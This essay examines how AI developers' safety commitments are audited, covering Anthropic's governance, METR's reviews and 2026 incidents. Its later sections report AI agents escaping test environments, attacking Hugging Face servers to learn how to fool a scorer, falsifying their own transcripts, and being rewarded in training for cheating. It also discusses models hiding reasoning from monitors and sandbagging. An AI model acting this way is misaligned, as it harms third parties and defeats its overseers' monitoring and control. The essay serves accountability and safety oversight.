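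The officer and the chief executive also have the final say on the company's risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Specialists draft the report and other employees criticise it. After approving the report, the two executives send it to the board with the employees' criticism.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust receives the same documents. It advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk and can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026.

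The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Otherwise, executives make the decision and inform them afterward. The board could presumably still step in, but the policy gives neither body its own auditors, so their information comes mainly from the people whose decisions they would be questioning.

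Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has done something closer to verification. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic published a critical review by two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, alongside it. Few companies publish their own staff's criticism. However, the policy does not mention the team, so nothing in it protects the team's budget or lets the team take a disagreement to the board.

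Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the report and helped design the policy, later said that the policy's original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a costly slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The quotation comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the findings of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' broken and weakened promises. Schuett wants internal auditors partly to counter this kind of pressure.

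### Reporting a breach of the policy

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic learns that a colleague left a worrying test result out of a risk report. She can raise this anonymously or under her own name. The recipients she can choose from include the responsible scaling officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If her complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

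Anthropic must investigate a report promptly, take corrective action if the report is right, and document what it found. It also promises to protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If a report is true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised version of the detailed procedure that added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

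This gives employees much of what Schuett hoped they would get from internal auditors. But the policy does not specify who investigates, require the investigator to find a root cause, or require anyone to confirm the fix.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

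### Lapses Anthropic has disclosed

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required it to. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one area, the policy required tests to show that a model was still a safe distance from a dangerous capability, but the tests were not designed to show this.

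Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the missing techniques systematically, and dealt with the other lapses mainly by changing the policy. The new version extended the deadline to six months, cleared up the ambiguity about replacing tests, and dropped the fixed safety margin. The changes may have been sensible, since Anthropic said the short deadline had led to rushed testing. But Anthropic itself decided that the requirements it had missed were the problem. An internal auditor would at least have given the board a separate opinion on whether to change the tests or the rules.

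More disclosures followed in the August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on it, has headings about unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. The policy allows Anthropic to depart from the safety practices in an earlier risk report as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy changes, so these were not necessarily breaches. This condition gives the company a reason to disclose problems, but it relies on staff to notice them and decide which are noteworthy.

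On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests. It blamed a misconfigured test environment run by another company. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and built software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The misconfiguration sounds like an immediate cause, so an auditor would also want to know who should have checked the environment before the tests began.

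### Internal and outside review under version 3

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, made the commitment to delay depend partly on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This commitment is harder to audit because a reviewer must judge how far behind competitors are, as well as compare the model's capabilities with its safeguards.

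The policy covers internal review in one sentence, which commits Anthropic to reviewing its implementation "regularly". It does not specify who carries out the review, how often, or who sees the result. A yearly meeting of the managers who run the programme would meet this commitment, as would an internal audit function that met the IIA's Standards.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside assessor to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is a compliance review in Homewood and colleagues' sense, so the assessor does not have to consider whether a risk report was correct.

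A separate kind of outside review does cover the reasoning in a risk report. It is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the published report leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report leaves out that much, but whether a model crosses the threshold is mainly the company's own judgement. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases.

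Anthropic's rules on who may do these reviews are much stricter than anything in the White House accord. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. The organisation's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report. Apart from confidential information, they may publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

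Employees can also act as a check, because they may notice if the public version of a report hides something important. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the complete report to all staff with regular security clearance. Version 3.4 changed this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share widely as the company grew. Version 3.4 also revised the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had already clarified that threshold in April and admits it is hard to define. An auditor comparing two risk reports would have to check that both used the same threshold.

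Anthropic also assesses its own progress on its longer-term safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company met its goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to work at least as well as Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find these workarounds, and the company made that comparison itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a review of its sabotage risk assessment by its own model, Claude. Claude might find errors that people missed, but it is not independent of the company that trains it.

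### What METR saw in 2025

METR's review of the 2025 pilot report shows in more detail what an outside assessor can learn from documents and interviews. The pilot report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might, without anyone telling it to, contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by weakening safety research or corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

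According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff began work on 20 August with an unredacted draft of the risk report. They also saw the Stress-Testing team's draft criticism, data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and internal evidence about how autonomous Opus 4 was. Anthropic answered questions in writing and on calls, and let METR speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

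METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that staff had not seen it deliberately underperform on tests. Anthropic answered with attestations that METR could not publish. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen these answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

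METR also took other facts on trust. Anthropic used estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR could not directly verify these estimates. Anthropic also told METR that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. In one interview, the reviewers could not have detected a careful attempt to mislead them.

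Even so, METR's questions uncovered a mistake. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out, which makes the monitoring less useful. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic could have found this without an outsider, but nobody there seems to have checked the claim thoroughly until METR asked.

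### Where METR disagreed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but found some of Anthropic's reasoning overconfident. It thought Opus 4 might act on simple bad motives without first reasoning about them in writing. Anthropic's evidence that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks would not rule this out. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it and behave better than usual.

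METR's third significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how hard some kinds of sabotage would be. How hard it is to corrupt training data, for instance, depends on the company's precautions. METR still considered the risk low because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had behaved acceptably, though neither reason would necessarily apply to later models.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic revised its report in response, so the final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. METR could confirm the revisions by reading the new draft of the report. It would have needed a later visit to confirm that Anthropic had followed its recommendations about company practices, such as keeping better records of incidents and testing monitoring software on deliberately misbehaving models.

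Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's own report reasonable.

### More access, and more redactions

The arrangement changed over the next year. In March 2026 METR published reviews of two drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, so readers could see how METR's opinion changed as Anthropic revised the report (METR 2026). METR promised another review if the final text differed in important ways. It had seen five passages that were left out of the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions. In May METR reviewed the original and updated versions of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research.

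METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot with several developers. Their agreements gave them no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

Reviewers had less access for the October 2026 review than before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators and expected later reviews to follow different rules.

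METR had much more access for its next assessment, published on 5 November, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the redacted information was important. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

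So METR could form a better-informed opinion than in 2025, but readers saw less of the evidence behind it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's conclusions without making the redacted details public.

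METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic's policy has no procedure for settling such a disagreement, and leaves the final decision on a risk assessment to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer.

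### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI had faced a more public argument about its safety framework in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics said the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this classification. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

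OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, according to Gallagher. The company said it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure this ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but if the safeguards depend on an ability nobody can measure well, the company has to decide what to do when it can't tell whether a model has it. Leaving the safeguards out until someone shows that the ability is present would reverse the burden of proof, as NASA's managers did during Columbia's last flight.

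As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the question before the model shipped. An internal auditor could have asked what the framework's authors meant, looked for earlier cases where staff had applied the rule, and told the board that the company was about to rely on a disputed reading. The board could then have clarified the rule or required the safeguards before the release. An outside assessor with a right to publish could have made the same checks and told the public about the dispute.

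California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a court might eventually interpret a disputed clause. But the ruling would come after the release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law is also only as demanding as the document it applies to. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, which leaves the more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. An audit against the thinner document would not check those promises.

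### Similar disputes at Google and xAI

The Midas Project has raised similar questions about Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations still applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. An auditor could have resolved this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the tested and released models.

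At xAI, the dispute was about which models the framework covered. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs code than when it only answers questions. An independent check before release would have made xAI defend the exception while it could still hold the model back.

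## Finding the causes of the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 the hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

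OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran many copies of each model as separate agents and meant each one to work alone, without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 agents began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95 percent of the agents used an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

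On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint report. OpenAI had all the records but was investigating itself. The outside investigators could see only what OpenAI gave them.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The table compares the two investigations. The second column follows Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

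| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Its own staff, with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist |
| Time | About five weeks | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Payment | OpenAI hired its advisers | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Records | Its own systems and millions of past training and test runs | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
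| Staff they could question | Its own | Nine OpenAI researchers, in some depth |
| Left open or out of scope | Why staff did not respond sooner to early warnings | Training, safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes |

CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI retained it to assist the company's outside lawyers rather than to report to the public.

OpenAI first invited the METR and Redwood team for two days. It gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, then another 200, and, late on the last day, the full contents of the message board. In their first draft, the team warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On the second visit, they tried to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that their transcripts were missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the transcripts covered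 about 30 percent of that activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had chosen the transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. They took 100 random messages and traced nearly all of them to their authors in the new set. They learned only on this third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which a two-day investigation would have missed.

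The investigators had no right to these extra visits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information. If OpenAI redacted something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it, the investigators had to say so. They reported no such case. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement during drafting and editing. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this, because they would not need an invitation.

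### What the agents were after

In an ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's technical account, described agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for test answers without knowing they were hacking.

The transcripts are evidence against both points. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to work out their flags without using the intended flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One decided not to take part, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

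OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, also describes this mistake. The technical report emphasizes agents trying to steal solutions more.

OpenAI's fix should depend on whether the agents were trying to get answers or to fool the scorer. If they were trying to get answers, keeping answers out of reach would remove much of the reason to break in. But agents trying to fool the scorer might have attacked any system that seemed to hold information about it.

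### Why written reasoning is uncertain evidence

Both accounts of the agents' motives rely on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. When an agent mentions both, its reasoning may not show which would have been enough to make it join.

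A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of why it acted. A model might act on a simple motive without writing it down, as METR had warned Anthropic in 2025, or write a justification that had little influence on what it did. The text from these agents was often so terse that the investigators could not understand parts of it. Readers see less of the original text than the investigators did, because OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

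Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. In this work, the model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to accept an agent's own view of events. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They also had no time to check its motive labels carefully.

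The agents' written reasoning deserves some weight. They wrote about cheating and faking evidence, and did not seem interested in disguising their thinking. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this text, which makes concealment less likely. The agents' actions also fit what they wrote. Some risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about the scorer, which would be odd if each agent wanted only to answer its own task.

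Even the record of actions is not fully reliable. Agents had falsified commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, apparently as small tests. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements seem to conflict, unless OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded the false results and nobody altered them afterwards. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not question it.

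An experiment would be better evidence of motive. Investigators could tell one group of agents that the scorer checks only the flag, tell another group nothing, and compare how often each attacks other systems. The METR and Redwood team could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

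### A test with impossible tasks

According to both reports, the design of the test was partly responsible for what happened. Some ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, although its creators did not plan this. OpenAI found that for 198 of the 898 tasks, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

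Wijk and colleagues cite a higher figure from ExploitGym's creators, who estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI would not count a task as unsolved if a model got the right flag another way, even if exploiting the intended flaw was impossible. Earlier cheating may therefore explain some of the gap.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and many ran for days, which gave them more chances to find each other. The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to join the message board. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also run the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products.

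After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. This is the closest either report comes to testing a cause, because OpenAI changed a condition and measured the effect. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so they did not check the result.

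### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also searched its training records for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, OpenAI told an agent to set the time on a social media post but gave it no way to do so. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time, and also received a reward.

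This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, also increased. OpenAI thinks agents learned to contact each other partly because it had trained its models to work in teams.

This is plausible, but OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what happened in July. Its evidence is that the behaviour increased during training and then appeared again in the test. Training a similar model without rewarding the cheating, then giving it the same test, would provide stronger evidence. That would be expensive, and an outsider would need the developer's help.

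No published outside investigation examined this part of OpenAI's explanation. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of the main model's training. One OpenAI researcher told the team that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but the team could not follow this up.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals.

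On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the shared service and took it offline. Security staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They removed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, even though other staff had traced an alert to a message board eight days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed.

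OpenAI says that before the break-in it monitored models' written reasoning mostly when its own staff used them for coding, and monitored research tests less. It now monitors much more of this work. It claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if that is right, an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the staff who received an alert let the test continue.

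The technical report does not explain that decision. The staff may have thought the activity was harmless, lacked the authority to stop an important test, or worried about delaying it. Each explanation calls for a different fix. OpenAI's plan includes clarifying who can pause or end a test after an incident, which suggests this was not clear enough before. The company said it was still reviewing how staff had responded.

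An outside investigator would need the on-call records, the messages between teams, the approval to restart on 7 July, and private interviews with the people involved. The METR and Redwood team's brief covered none of these. OpenAI chose a period that began on 26 June, which excluded the observations in May. The period included the June alert, but the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. They saw only one transcript from before the service was rebuilt and relied on OpenAI's attestation that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between.

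OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of its foundation's board took part in the internal review of the investigation and the planned fixes. OpenAI does not mention an internal audit team.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed the organisational causes of the shuttle's loss separately from the foam strike. In August 2026, most of the equivalent list for the Hugging Face break-in was still missing. The outsiders had reconstructed a complicated attack and corrected the first impression of why it happened. OpenAI did not let them look for its causes in training and management, so it is unknown whether they could have found them.

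### Is misconfiguration a root cause?

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment run by another company. OpenAI later said that the Hugging Face break-in was separate from incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

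In the OpenAI case, a misconfiguration was one cause of the break-in but not the root cause. OpenAI's agents used a service on Modal, a cloud computing platform, as a base for the attack. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that a customer had left the service open to anyone on the internet. Securing the service would have made the attack harder, but the agents already had another way to reach the internet, and the impossible tasks and the rewards for cheating would have remained.

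OpenAI's report warns that agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration even if everything else is set up perfectly. People will keep making such mistakes, so correcting one setting does little to prevent the next incident. A more likely root cause is a test in which one wrong setting can let a model reach other people's computers. The escape-blocking software that Anthropic built afterwards addresses this better than correcting the original setting would.

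To get further, an investigator would have to ask why the setting was wrong and why nobody noticed before the test began. The answers might be in the history of changes to the test environment, the developer's instructions to the contractor, and any record that someone checked the environment was sealed. If nobody checked, the investigator would want to know who decided to start the test without a check.

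She would also have to ask why the model attacked a real system once it could reach one. A mistake in the set-up explains how the model got out, but another model might have stopped when it detected that it was on a stranger's server. To answer this, she would need transcripts, training records and, ideally, a chance to run the model again. Comparing incidents across companies would also help. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. If models behave this way in many different set-ups, a mistake in one set-up is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

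When a contractor runs the test, it owns some of the evidence. An assessor with full access to the developer might still be unable to see who changed a setting or received an alert, unless the contract between the developer and the contractor allows it. The contractor may also be one of the outside firms that developers rely on to check their models. It should hand over its records, but someone else should investigate, because a firm explaining its own mistake has the same conflict of interest as a developer doing so.

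## Confirming fixes: OpenAI from August to November 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from working in its research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

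The company also had reason to slow down because, as it announced on 7 August, it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August a significant share of the Astra work had yet to move to more secure systems.

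### What changed in August

OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which models run code. It redesigned its network controls so that one compromised program or service would not be enough to give a model internet access. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. In July, the agents had used a shared service to leave each other messages.

New monitoring software inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI wants an alert to go out within 30 minutes of the software detecting worrying activity. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule was at least as important as the software, because in June staff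 on call had seen an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had both written the new requirements and decided that it had met them. Ten days earlier, it had said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed.

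### The September incident

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an OpenAI research model reached the live internet during a different kind of task. The task was to find information about a blog post's author using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send a test question to a public chatbot. The test worked, and the model sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four were about ways to reach more of the web.

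Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. OpenAI had allowed the run based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was wrong, but the second seems to have been correct, because a human reviewer acknowledged an alert.

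But the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Neither assumption covered what would happen after an alert went out.

OpenAI abandoned the training of that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported a looser condition from a company statement, which said OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI developed. An auditor could check whether OpenAI had closed a gap and finished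 its tests, but could do little to check a condition based on the company's confidence.

In late September OpenAI also called for safety cases. These could help auditors confirm fixes, because auditors can test each assumption written in a safety case. For this run, an auditor could have tried to reach the internet from inside the training environment, then raised a false alert to see whether the run stopped.

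### A failed fix, a new fault or better detection?

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, took the September incident as a sign that the upgrades after July were insufficient. There is a good case for this. OpenAI had wanted its network to withstand any single failure, but one gap let the model out. It had also planned in August to clarify who could stop a test, yet staff were still unsure in September. If the alert was the most serious kind, they exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

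The immediate fault was different, though. In July hundreds of agents taking a hacking test attacked another company, while in September one agent with a search task asked a chatbot questions. The root causes look more alike, since in both incidents a single weakness in the set-up let a model reach other people's computers.

Detection had improved. OpenAI announced its part in the July attack five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, whereas in September its own monitoring flagged the run while it was still going. Better detection can also make a company's record look worse. Hours before it announced the second pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. By late October, as part of a review of past records, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These cases are evidence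 against the August fixes only if they happened after OpenAI made those fixes.

So the monitoring seems to have worked in September, but the measures for containing a model and stopping a run seem not to have. Those measures may have failed, or OpenAI may not yet have applied them to this run, since on 18 August it had only "started implementing" its new requirements. OpenAI's records could show which.

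| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The fix failed | The August controls covered this run, and someone had approved its network restrictions before it began |
| The fix was unfinished | The run was using older controls and waiting to move |
| The fault was new | A change to the network after the August checks opened the gap |
| Detection improved | The gap was older than July, and earlier models had used it without anyone noticing |

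More than one of these could be true. An investigator could also run the recorded activity from 20 September through the monitoring software OpenAI used in July, to see whether that software would have raised an alert. She would learn less from a count of incidents, because the count rises when a company runs more agents or monitors them more closely. She would need the number of attempted escapes per thousand runs, measured with the same software before and after the fix.

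OpenAI reported that the training already penalised what the model did. Because training is meant to reduce such behaviour gradually, one attempt partway through is weak evidence that the penalty was useless. But the attempt does show that a penalty cannot replace a sealed network while the model is still learning.

### Back to training in October

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated across boundaries meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting down a run. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

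This was a tougher test than waiting for a model to misbehave, and OpenAI published an unflattering result. The result also suggests that the August work had left gaps other than the one the model found on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's careful conclusion that it had found no way for agents to get online that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't rule out routes that take some effort, or routes that the monitors would detect. The monitors did detect the model in September, but it carried on for more than two hours.

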